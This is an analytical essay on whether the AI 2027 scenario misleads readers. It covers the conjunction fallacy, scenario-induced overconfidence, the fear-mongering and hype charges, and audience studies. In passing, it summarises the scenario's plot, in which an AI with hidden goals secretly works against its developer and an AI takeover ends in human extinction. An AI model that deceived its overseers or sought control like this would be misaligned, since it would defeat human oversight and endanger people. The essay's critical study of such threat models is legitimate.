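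### Why added detail can feel like added evidence

The case against detailed scenarios starts from a rule of probability called the conjunction rule. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Chinese spies steal a leading model's weights next year, and a 40% chance that the White House retaliates with cyberattacks if they do. The chance of both is 20%. Adding further details, such as the month of the theft, can lower that chance but not raise it.

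People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a simpler one. Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

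The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked another 119 people to rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, which gave them less reason to read it that way. Still, 82% rated the longer statement higher. Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* quotes a further reply to the objection. In one version of the experiment, each person saw only one of the two statements, listed among other statements, and so had no contrast to misread. The longer statement got an average rank of 3.3 and the shorter one 4.4, where 1 meant most probable. Training reduces the error somewhat. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made it on the rating scale.

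An experiment on professional forecasters is more comparable to AI 2027. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman recruited 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The first group's average was 0.14%. The second group's was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though its outcome required the same suspension plus an invasion. (These are geometric means, which limit the pull of a few very high answers.) The forecasters also rated a fall in American oil consumption combined with a rise in oil prices as more likely than the fall alone.

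They attribute this to people finding it more natural to ask how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred. A Russian invasion of Poland would make a diplomatic break quite likely, and that impression raises their estimate for the whole sequence, even though the invasion itself is unlikely. AI 2027 has a causal link like this on almost every page. The theft of the weights explains the arms race, and the arms race explains why the committee keeps Agent-4 running. A reader who accepts each link may forget that every added link makes the whole sequence less likely.

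The warning was old on LessWrong, where the post *Conjunction Fallacy* asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

In AI 2027's defence, the Istanbul result shows that the two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but it doesn't show which group was wrong. The forecasters who gave 0.14% may not have thought of Poland, in which case their estimate was too low and the scenario would have corrected it. Tversky and Kahneman say people may overestimate the vivid event, underestimate the bare one, or do both. They also accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they call it highly misleading to use scenarios as the main instrument for judging probability. A reader who had never seen a route from chatbots to human extinction might reasonably raise their estimate of the risk after reading AI 2027, but they could still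 raise it too far.

### Tetlock's experiments with scenarios

Philip Tetlock's experiments help to distinguish a useful correction from an overreaction. Consultants sell scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, and Tetlock tried them on political experts in work described in *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked the experts to imagine various ways Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop, and collected their probabilities before and after.

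The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, in the Canadian case, the average total was 158%. Each future had become easier to picture and so seemed more likely, but the experts had not lowered the probability of any other outcome to compensate. Bringing a total of 158% back to 100% means dividing every figure by 1.58, which lowers a 50% estimate to about 32%.

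Correcting for overlooked futures can't by itself explain this, because some of the experts' other estimates should then have gone down. Caplan adds that they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of the book also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, is more cautious and describes the evidence of lost accuracy as limited. So the experiments are strong evidence that scenarios inflate probabilities, but weaker evidence that they make forecasts less accurate.

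LeCompte also reports that scenarios inflated judgement more when they were more detailed, and when they described change rather than continuity. AI 2027 has both features, as it describes extremely rapid change in great detail.

The people most affected were also the ones who usually forecast best. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were generally more accurate, but in the scenario exercises, the foxes who specialised in the topic inflated their probabilities the most. Hedgehogs avoided this error because they dismissed odd hypotheticals. If this carries over to AI, AI 2027 is most likely to mislead open-minded readers who know the field.

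AI Futures Project admits that writing a scenario can also make its authors more confident while they remain confused about the parts they glossed over. It calls anchoring on one scenario "perhaps the biggest risk" of the method. It explains in a footnote that people rate an event as likelier when they can easily imagine it, and few people have imagined 2027 as thoroughly as this group. Kokotajlo's median shifted later by a year while they were writing, which is some evidence that they resisted the effect. But their exercises all began with the superhuman coder already built, and after 30 rounds it may be hard to keep in mind the futures in which nobody builds one.

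Tetlock's experiments don't show how much AI 2027 changed its readers' views, because his experts invented many scenarios and the public read one. The evidence on its readers is anecdotal. In the comments on AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo repeated that the group's medians had been later than 2027. A hardware engineer replied that he was far from the only person to take 2027 as a high-confidence date. A proper test would give some people the whole story and others a one-page summary of the same claims, then ask each group how likely it is that AI will take over by 2030. If the story's readers gave higher figures, the researchers would still have to find out whether they had learned more reasons to expect a takeover or only more details about one.

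### Eight lottery tickets

Marcus supposed that the dark ending of AI 2027 needs eight things to happen. He gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and assumed for simplicity that they were independent. Multiplying these chances gives 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He concluded that the chance of this ending was "indistinguishable from zero" and that an asteroid was vastly more likely to hit him.

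The result depends almost entirely on the 5%:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

Marcus names several candidate steps, including making AI agents reliable, technical breakthroughs in how models think and remember, particular political choices, and humans giving up without a fight. He doesn't list eight steps and estimate each. Five per cent might be fair for some steps, but he gives no argument for using it for all of them.

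The assumption of independence distorts the result even more. The correct calculation multiplies together the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Many steps in AI 2027 make the later ones likelier. A company that already has a superhuman coder, for example, is much closer to a superhuman AI researcher than a company that doesn't. If the first step has Marcus's 5% chance but each later step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 0.05 × 0.8⁷, or about 1%. Even if every step has a 5% chance on its own, the total could be as high as 5% if all eight steps happen together or not at all, which is more than a billion times higher than he calculated.

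Steps can also make each other less likely. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argued that AI progress will slow as AI becomes more important, because start-ups turn into corporate service providers, customers use up the chips that researchers want, and the public pushes back. The *AI 2027* team agreed that these effects are real, but thought the takeoff would take about a year and happen mostly out of public view, before they could slow it much. Marcus's multiplication leaves out the empirical question of whether each success makes the next one more or less likely.

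He also wrote that the whole scenario fails if any single step fails. That is true of the exact story, but few people worry about that particular story, which ends with engineered creatures, related to humans as corgis are to wolves, approving of everything they see on their office screens. They worry about losing control of AI, which could happen in many ways. If a thousand different stories each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening, there would be a 20% chance that one of them happened. The authors say, for example, that their larger forecast doesn't change if AI turns out to be bad at manipulating people, so that part of the story could be wrong without making anyone safer. Steven Novella, in *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), thought the scenario unlikely as a whole but its basic elements "all individually plausible". He suggested adding 20 years to the timeline and asked, "Does that make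 you feel much better?"

Much of what Marcus said holds without the number. He was right that the exact story is very unlikely, that people are bad at estimating probability from vivid scenarios, and that AI 2027 doesn't put odds on other scenarios. The authors did publish probabilities for dates, and he praised the supplement on superhuman coding as thoughtful. But the website gives no comparable figures for the theft of the weights, the AI's hidden goals or the committee's vote, so readers can't tell which events the authors think likely and which they made up to keep the plot moving. The authors admit this is a general weakness of scenarios, because it is awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". They recommend footnotes and supplements as a remedy, and AI 2027 has many of both, but they help only people who read them.

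The defence that a scenario only has to resemble the future also has a drawback. The more loosely the authors define resemblance, the more likely it is that some outcome will count as a match, and the less the scenario predicts.

### Three shocks and a bias towards speed

Soon after *AI 2027* was published, a reader called Yitzi wrote *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest slow the growth of computing power and delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The *AI 2027* team was delighted to see an alternative and agreed that it could happen. It explained that a crash, a war and public unrest might each have a 30% chance. A scenario made of the most likely events would then leave out all three, even though at least one of them would probably happen.

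If the three shocks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the chance of at least one is about 66%. The possibilities divide up like this:

| What happens | Chance |
|---|---|
| No shock | 34.3% |
| Only a market crash | 14.7% |
| Only a war over Taiwan | 14.7% |
| Only public unrest | 14.7% |
| Exactly two of the three | 18.9% |
| All three | 2.7% |

AI 2027 follows the first row, which is more than twice as likely as any other combination but still wrong about two times in three. Whenever it is wrong, events go more slowly than in the story. Yitzi's version follows the last row, which is much less likely, as the team pointed out.

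This explains how a group can choose the most plausible event at every step and still end up with a story it considers too fast, and why the group's median dates were later than 2027. Tversky and Kahneman described the same bias in general terms. People tend to favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing.

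The 66% needs the same caution as Marcus's figure, because these shocks aren't independent either. A war over Taiwan, for example, would probably crash the stock market. If the three always happened together, the chance of at least one would be only 30%. But many more than three things could slow AI down, and surprises can also speed it up, like the acceleration METR reported in November 2026. The bias towards speed is therefore a reason to expect a story like this to run early, but we can't infer from it how early, or that such a story always will.

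### Several futures, with odds

The obvious remedy is to write several scenarios, and other organisations have done so. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, has five, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. The Centre started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer is a year ahead of everyone else. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, it discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, then grouped the rest. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, also has five scenarios, built from six uncertainties, for civil servants to test policies against.

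A reader of either set is unlikely to conclude that AI has only one possible future, but these scenarios give up much of what makes AI 2027 useful as a forecast. Centre for Future Generations states that its scenarios are not predictive. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five of its scenarios, so nobody will be able to say which one came true. Sets of scenarios can also be selective. Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful models are freely downloadable but not misused on a large scale. It did not consider these futures unlikely, but left them out because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers. Tetlock's experts gave probabilities that added up to 158% after imagining several futures, so adding more stories without numbers may only make every future seem likelier.

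Detailed stories have to come with probabilities. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) argued for combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting, though followers of the two approaches often see them as opposed. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes the combination as several alternative futures plus "hard probabilities" on possible events. The RAND programme whose leaderboard Lifland tops has since worked with Metaculus, a forecasting platform, on a five-step version called *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. It brings together subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results.

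Evidence suggests that a little arithmetic helps. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a forecasting project that trained some participants in probability and others in developing scenarios, for less than an hour a year. The scenario training covered assumptions, driving forces, and best and worst cases, but it also taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. Collins calls the training a rare exception to the rule that teaching people about their biases does little to improve their decisions.

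The wording of a question also matters. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the second, which is impossible. When other students were asked how many of 100 men in the survey fit each description, the error rate fell to 25%, and to 11% among those who first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55.

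AI 2027 could easily state, beside each major turn in the plot, how many of 100 futures that reach that point its authors expect to include it. Such turns include a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, a stolen model and an AI with hidden goals. Readers could multiply the figures and see how quickly the probability of the whole story falls. The story could also have moved at the pace of its authors' median forecasts, which would have removed some of the bias towards speed, though not the effect of vividness. The two endings cover a narrower range of futures than they seem to, because they share everything up to October 2027. Comparing them teaches readers about the choice between racing and slowing down, but not about futures in which Agent-4 doesn't exist by then.

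The AI Futures Project did try to get other people to write alternatives, offering $2,500 for a high-quality scenario. It named three existing scenarios that would meet its standard, including *AI and Leviathan* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. The page announcing the prizes lists no winners, and it is unclear whether the group has paid any. The prize is also small for this kind of work, since AI 2027 took a team more than a year.

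Some alternatives appeared anyway. David Abecassis, who had contributed ideas and feedback early in the project, wrote another branch of the story, which the group links to. The group discussed Yitzi's timeline in more detail than any other, and its reply gave readers a clearer idea of the odds than the scenario had. But the reply appeared on the group's blog, several weeks after the story came out.

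## The charge of fear-mongering

A vivid story can unintentionally make a danger feel more likely than it is. Fear-mongering is a more serious accusation, because it means exaggerating a danger, knowingly or carelessly, to frighten people.

A weather forecaster who expects a hurricane to hit the coast will frighten the people who live there when she warns them. If the storm veers out to sea, she was wrong, but she wasn't fear-mongering. She would have been fear-mongering if she had thought the chance was 20% and, to scare people into leaving, told them the storm was nearly certain to hit, even though she meant to save their lives. The same would be true if she had picked the most alarming figure for that purpose and never checked it.

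The charge of fear-mongering against AI 2027 depends on whether its authors believed what they wrote, whether they were careful enough, and whether they overstated the danger. How frightened readers become is a separate matter, because a fair warning may terrify people more than an exaggerated one. But some critics care mainly about the effect, and think AI 2027 leaves people panicking or makes the problem worse.

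Other people use the word for any public talk of extinction. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. (An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.) The editors contrasted these narratives with serious discussion of "actual risks". In doing so they assumed that extinction isn't an actual risk, which is what the two sides disagree about.

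### The critics

Marcus thinks the purpose of AI 2027 is to "stir up fear about AI" so that people will act. He mostly approves of that purpose, because he thinks too many people are passive and the United States has passed almost no laws on the risks of AI. But he objects to its methods, and with help from the novelist Ewan Morrison he identified literary techniques that he thinks hide holes in the argument. For instance, when the story ought to explain how Agent-3 works, it describes what the president has heard about it instead. Early passages use fairly neutral language about the AIs, while later ones describe them in emotional, human terms. Marcus concludes that AI 2027 presents a worst case, the dark ending, as its central case.

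He also thinks the fear backfires. Besides helping AI companies raise money, he argues, it makes superintelligence seem unstoppable, and a plot about conflict with China gives hawks in both countries a reason to develop AI faster. This is a plausible guess about how readers react, but he offers no evidence from readers.

Emily (2025) made a harsher accusation in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, published in the newsletter of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a podcast that criticizes inflated claims about AI. She called documents like AI 2027 "dishonest or disguised fan fiction". Fan fiction is set in a world someone else invented, and she argues that the world here comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and like-minded writers. The story, in her view, makes sense only to readers who already know that world and its logic.

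She also writes that the authors are so deep in their own fandom that they probably don't see it as one, which weakens her argument. If so, they aren't disguising anything, and she is describing something closer to carelessness than dishonesty. But she is right that the story relies on assumptions many people don't share. Kevin Roose, the *New York Times* columnist whose piece The Star reprinted, agreed with the authors that powerful AI is coming soon, but even he wasn't convinced that a superhuman coder would automatically pick up the other skills it needs to become generally intelligent. The second half of the plot depends on that step.

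Roose thought this kind of forecasting was worth doing, but he warned that dramatised predictions can "veer into apocalyptic fantasies". They can also miss duller outcomes, such as one in which AI mostly behaves well and causes little trouble. Neither ending of AI 2027 includes that outcome. An author can exaggerate a danger without writing anything false, just by choosing which futures to show.

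### What the authors believed

Kokotajlo estimated a 70% chance of catastrophe the year before the scenario came out. Someone with that estimate doesn't need to exaggerate to write the race ending, because he thinks something about as bad is more likely than not. The website arguably presents a more hopeful picture than his estimate does. People survive in one of its two endings, and he told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice in fields such as AI safety, that this ending shows humanity "getting quite lucky".

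When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, which, according to 80,000 Hours, meant giving up millions of dollars in equity. People rarely make such sacrifices for claims they know to be false, so his refusal suggests that he believed what he was saying, though he could still be wrong.

He did want to alarm people. He told 80,000 Hours that part of the motivation was to "wake up the world". He said that many researchers inside the AI companies expect something like AI 2027 to happen, while outsiders find it easy to dismiss what the companies' leaders say as marketing. He wanted the public to see what these people are trying to build and how they expect it to go. This is close to the motive Marcus attributed to him. But that motive alone doesn't make the scenario fear-mongering, just as it wouldn't make a hurricane warning fear-mongering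 if the forecaster expected the hurricane.

His manner with Roose also doesn't suggest that he was trying to stir up fear, since a campaigner would probably have prepared better answers. Asked what life would be like in 2030, he said he wasn't sure, and described a good outcome in which most people's lives had hardly changed. If things went badly, he said, "Maybe the sky would be filled with pollution, and the people would be dead?" Roose wrote that he said this nonchalantly.

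Most of this evidence concerns Kokotajlo, and the other four authors may be more or less worried than he is. The evidence makes deliberate exaggeration unlikely, but it doesn't rule out carelessness.

### Whether the danger is exaggerated

Most AI researchers are much less pessimistic than Kokotajlo. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because some researchers gave much higher figures. Kokotajlo's 70% is 14 times the median, but his estimate included any catastrophic harm to humanity, which is broader than the survey question. The survey is also now three years old.

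Researchers who build AI aren't necessarily experts on its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the risks may make people worry, which would give Kokotajlo some support. But it may be that people who already worry are the ones who read about AI safety, in which case the finding is little help in deciding who is right.

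Even a 5% chance of extinction would justify a loud warning, but not telling people that extinction will happen unless they change course. Whether the race ending exaggerates the danger therefore depends on the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure. When Marcus calls that ending a worst case, he is disagreeing with Kokotajlo about this probability, not showing that Kokotajlo said something false.

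The charge has some substance on the dates, which are easier to judge because the authors said what they believed. Shortly before publication, Kokotajlo told Roose that the group predicted AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". By then his median and Lifland's were both later than that. A newspaper reader would have expected the danger sooner, and with more certainty, than the authors did. A prominent note about the medians appeared on the website only months later, and errors in the timelines model had also made the danger look nearer.

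AI 2027 carelessly exaggerated, by a few years, how soon the danger would arrive. But the charge of fear-mongering also requires an intention to frighten, and the evidence for that is thin. Alexander disclosed on launch day that Kokotajlo's median forecast was later than 2027, and the group published later dates within the year. Someone who had chosen 2027 to scare people would have had little reason to do either.

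### The video

Far more people have encountered AI 2027 through a video than through its text. 80,000 Hours estimates that about a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The video, *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), came out on 9 July 2025 as the first long film from AI in Context, 80,000 Hours' new YouTube channel. Its makers had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reported 8.9 million by December 2025, and *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reported in March 2026 that the total had passed 10 million.

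The video was cheap for an audience of that size. Messinger put the direct costs at about $50,000 and the total at about $160,000, including roughly 450 hours of staff time. By December people had watched it for 1.4 million hours, so each hour of viewing cost about 11 cents.

Although 80,000 Hours made the video, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project appears in it, and the "Watch" link beside the title of *AI 2027* leads to it. The project can't be held responsible for every line of somebody else's script, but it chose to send its readers to the video.

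The script is gentler than the original in one respect, because it leaves out the biological weapons. The narrator, Aric Floyd, says there is "no sudden apocalypse". The AI goes about its own business until humanity dies out, much as people displaced chimpanzees to build a city. The video also says that events are very unlikely to unfold exactly as the story describes, and it includes critics, one of whom thinks AGI will take at least a decade and probably much longer.

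In other respects the video is more frightening than its source. Near the start Floyd says that AI 2027 "predicts the extinction of the human race" unless people make different choices, but the website presents the scenario as one of many possible futures. He never mentions that the authors' median dates were later than 2027. After the critics have spoken, he tells viewers that none of them doubts "we're headed for a wild future" and that they disagree only about timing. This overstates their agreement, since one of them had just said that people had been wrongly announcing AGI for 12 or 15 years.

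The order matters because few people watch a long video to the end. This one runs well over half an hour, and its 8.9 million views add up to 1.4 million hours, or about nine and a half minutes per view. Some viewers will have left at once and others will have finished it, but many must have heard the line about extinction in the introduction and missed the critics, who appear after both endings.

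The video's makers wanted to move people. In announcing the channel, Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd said it would "inform, entertain, and energize". They began with a story because they thought explaining why AI might threaten humanity would need more trust than a new channel had. One viewer who had already read AI 2027 told them the video was more affecting than the text. Messinger later listed the "emotional weight at the end" among the likely reasons for the video's success, along with the presenter, the cinematic look and repeated testing of titles and thumbnails. Viewers seem to have liked it, with 97.3% of their ratings positive. Some critics called it alarmist or fear-mongering, and others disliked its treatment of China or thought it too speculative.

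### What viewers were supposed to do

One version of the charge is that AI 2027 scares people and then leaves them with nothing to do. The video does offer some loose suggestions. Floyd tells viewers that besides enthusiasm or indifference, they can "stress out about it a lot" and perhaps act. He says the world needs better research, better policy and more accountability for AI companies. He asks viewers to talk to friends and family, and perhaps to send the video to a sceptical friend or their member of Congress. Links below the video lead to reading, courses, jobs and volunteering. The launch post, 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, also links to advice from the AI 2027 team on what people can do.

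Messinger wrote that the team had no good data on who was watching or whether the video changed viewers' behaviour. The team wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure how. Its estimates of the value of an hour's viewing ranged from a three-hundredth to a third of that of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. By March 2026 Messinger and Floyd thought they could have made the next steps clearer, so they built a new page to go with their third long video.

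Kokotajlo heard the same complaint. He told 80,000 Hours that many people had called AI 2027 depressing and asked for something positive to work towards, and he said his group's next major scenario would try to provide it. The criticism was fair, and the group largely accepted it. But omitting instructions makes a warning incomplete, which doesn't mean that it exaggerates the danger.

Other people who worry about AI have also been turning to mass persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive that uses influencers and film to convince the public that superintelligent AI could end human civilisation. One participant, who founded the AI-risk nonprofit Palisade Research, had decided that the field now had plenty of research and needed people to explain it. The trailer for a documentary featuring him had 5.8 million views.

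### Whether such warnings frighten people

Researchers have run several experiments on warnings about AI. None tested AI 2027 or the video, and no other study seems to have done so, but the experiments can still show whether messages of this kind tend to cause panic.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang that comes closest to testing the effect of a date like AI 2027's. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups each read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by a certain year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth got no date. Reading a date made people slightly more worried about losing their jobs, but it hardly changed their support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income.

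Only the 2060 group showed a statistically significant rise in worry. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable. When the survey took place, 2026 was about as far away as 2027 was when AI 2027 came out. The experiment can't show whether people react to extinction as they do to unemployment. If they do, an early date is a poor way to scare the public, though it may be a better way to attract journalists.

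Messages about extinction also do badly when people compare them with messages about other worries. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth.

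This method ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message can still worry people. It also measures what people say would move them to sign a petition or contact a representative, which may not match what they do. Trippenbach and colleagues mention AI 2027 as a story the public can easily dismiss, because people underestimate exponential growth and find the scenario unrealistic, but they base this on an argument from psychology rather than on their results. The video's 10 million views show that many people were at least willing to start watching.

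Some arguments even reassure people. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a survey that asked people how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them a short argument, and asked again. In the first round, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them. On average, they rated every argument, including the control, between 2 and 3 out of 5 for how compelling it was. The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective. The video also opens with this kind of appeal, presenting Kokotajlo's record and mentioning the world's most cited computer scientist.

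A larger study tested the *Nature* editors' worry that talk of doom distracts people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people, who saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits. They found no such distraction. The participants, who were from the United States and Britain according to the University of Zurich, were much more worried about present harms than about future catastrophe. Reading a headline is much less exposure than reading a long story, but the result doesn't support the idea that concern about future catastrophe must displace concern about present harms.

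All of these messages were short, and AI 2027 is long and vivid. Vividness seems to matter. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people read a story about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions followed one victim and others gave statistics. Every story raised concern, but the stories about a victim raised it more, and the researchers attributed the difference to vividness. AI 2027 has plenty of vivid detail but hardly any individual victims. Its characters are mostly officials, executives and AIs, and it passes quickly over the deaths of billions of people. A scenario written to produce as much fear as possible would probably have followed some of the victims.

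The largest effect came from a much longer event, held at Harvard in March 2026, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience on the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. The table leaves out the one person who had never heard of the subject.

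| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, a shift of just one of the seven broad bands people could choose from. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. There was no control group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for a danger may feel some pressure to agree. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title, and their median estimate before the talk was ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023.

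The differences by familiarity are still relevant to AI 2027, because newcomers changed their views most and gained the most confidence in their answers. Many of the video's viewers were probably newcomers too. If they reacted the same way, the script's omissions matter more than they would for an expert audience, because newcomers wouldn't know that the authors expected events to take longer.

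## The charge of hype that helps AI companies

Some critics think AI 2027 helps the companies it warns about, whatever its authors intended, because a warning about AI can also advertise it. Anyone who predicts that a company will soon build a machine able to do every job, and perhaps to kill everyone, is also predicting that the company will own the most valuable product in history.

### Reading the story as a pitch

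The blogger SE Gyges made the most detailed version of this charge, in a long review in August 2025 that began with OpenAI's accounts. In 2024 the company took in $3.7 billion and spent about $9 billion. It expected to lose $8 billion in 2025 and was trying to raise $40 billion. At that rate of loss, the new money would last:

40 ÷ 8 = 5 years

So OpenAI would run out of money by about 2030. It had perhaps another $10 billion in the bank, but it owed Microsoft a fifth of its future revenue and had promised large sums for data centres. Gyges argued that selling more ChatGPT subscriptions wouldn't save it, because rivals offered something similar at a similar price, and that it couldn't cut research without falling behind. The losses made sense only if research would soon lead to products far more profitable than anything OpenAI was selling.

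Gyges thought that someone asking investors for $40 billion could simply read *AI 2027* aloud to them. In the scenario, a company called OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing alone. By October 2027 its revenue has reached $191 billion a year and it is worth $8 trillion. Its American rivals become less prominent, and the only named rival, the Chinese company DeepCent, is always behind. The US government becomes a customer, then helps to guard the company, and in one ending gives it other companies' computing power.

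Gyges thought the authors probably meant well and didn't accuse them of lying, but argued that Kokotajlo had spent years hearing OpenAI's account of itself and could no longer see outside it. Gyges compared him to someone who leaves a religion but keeps most of its beliefs. On this reading, the two endings express a believer's complaint that OpenAI has become greedy.

Several details of the argument are wrong. *AI 2027* includes American competitors three to nine months behind OpenBrain. Some of them match OpenBrain's older public model in early 2026, and in July 2027 they lobby for regulations to slow it down. Taking their data centres is only a contingency plan in the main story, but the president carries it out in the slowdown ending. Gyges also misread the claim that AI makes OpenBrain's research 50% faster as meaning 50% faster than its competitors' research. The comparison is with OpenBrain's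 own research without AI, and Gyges admitted the mistake when a reader pointed it out.

The timing also matches less closely than Gyges suggests. By Gyges's own calculation, OpenAI had enough money to last until about 2030, more than two years after superintelligence arrives in the story. AGI arriving at almost any point in the 2020s would have been in time to rescue the company, so the match is little evidence of why the authors chose 2027.

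Marcus made a shorter version of the charge, calling stories like this "practically marketing materials for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic". The companies want people to believe that AGI is imminent so that they can raise huge sums. Marcus thinks their case that it is imminent is badly flawed, and that a gripping story by outsiders distracts people from the flaws. That is plausible, because an investor who discounts a company's claims about itself may trust a group with nothing to sell. Marcus accepts that the authors want to slow the race, but he thinks they are speeding it up.

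### What happens to OpenBrain

One reply is that OpenBrain is a composite of several companies rather than OpenAI. The narrator of the 80,000 Hours video calls it "a fictional composite of the leading AI companies", but AI 2027 says only that the company is fictional. Gyges wasn't persuaded, partly because a company as rich as Google wouldn't need to sell models it thought were dangerous. Marcus thought he saw a thinly veiled jab at Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Many readers will think of OpenAI, and the name OpenBrain encourages them to.

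The better reply is that OpenBrain comes out of the story very badly. Chinese spies steal its model. It wrongly assures the president that its systems are fully obedient. Outside testers retrain Agent-3-mini on biological weapons data and find it frighteningly good at helping amateurs design a weapon, and a week later OpenBrain releases the model to the public. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove. By October, Congress is subpoenaing its executives, the White House has considered replacing its chief executive, and government officials have joined a committee that helps run it. OpenBrain has also put an AI in charge of its cybersecurity, and that AI is secretly working against the company. In the race ending, everyone dies, including OpenBrain's shareholders.

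A company writing its own pitch would leave most of this out. But an investor could believe the part about revenue and ignore the part about extinction, especially since the revenue comes first. The danger might even make the product more attractive, since an AI that could outwit governments could presumably also do useful work for a company. The plot is therefore good evidence that the authors weren't trying to promote OpenAI, but weaker evidence that their work couldn't be used to promote it.

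### Kokotajlo's equity

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and, according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, wrote that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". His departure is often cited as proof that he wouldn't promote OpenAI, but accounts of what he gave up by leaving differ.

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that, among other things, banned them for life from criticising the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reported that anyone who refused could lose all the equity they had earned. Kokotajlo refused, and wrote at the time that the equity he was giving up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth.

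Kokotajlo kept his equity, contrary to what 80,000 Hours says. *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, an encyclopedia entry, says that about $2 million was at risk and that by May 2024 he had confirmed he still had his vested equity. After the agreements became public, OpenAI told former staff in a memo, quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed.

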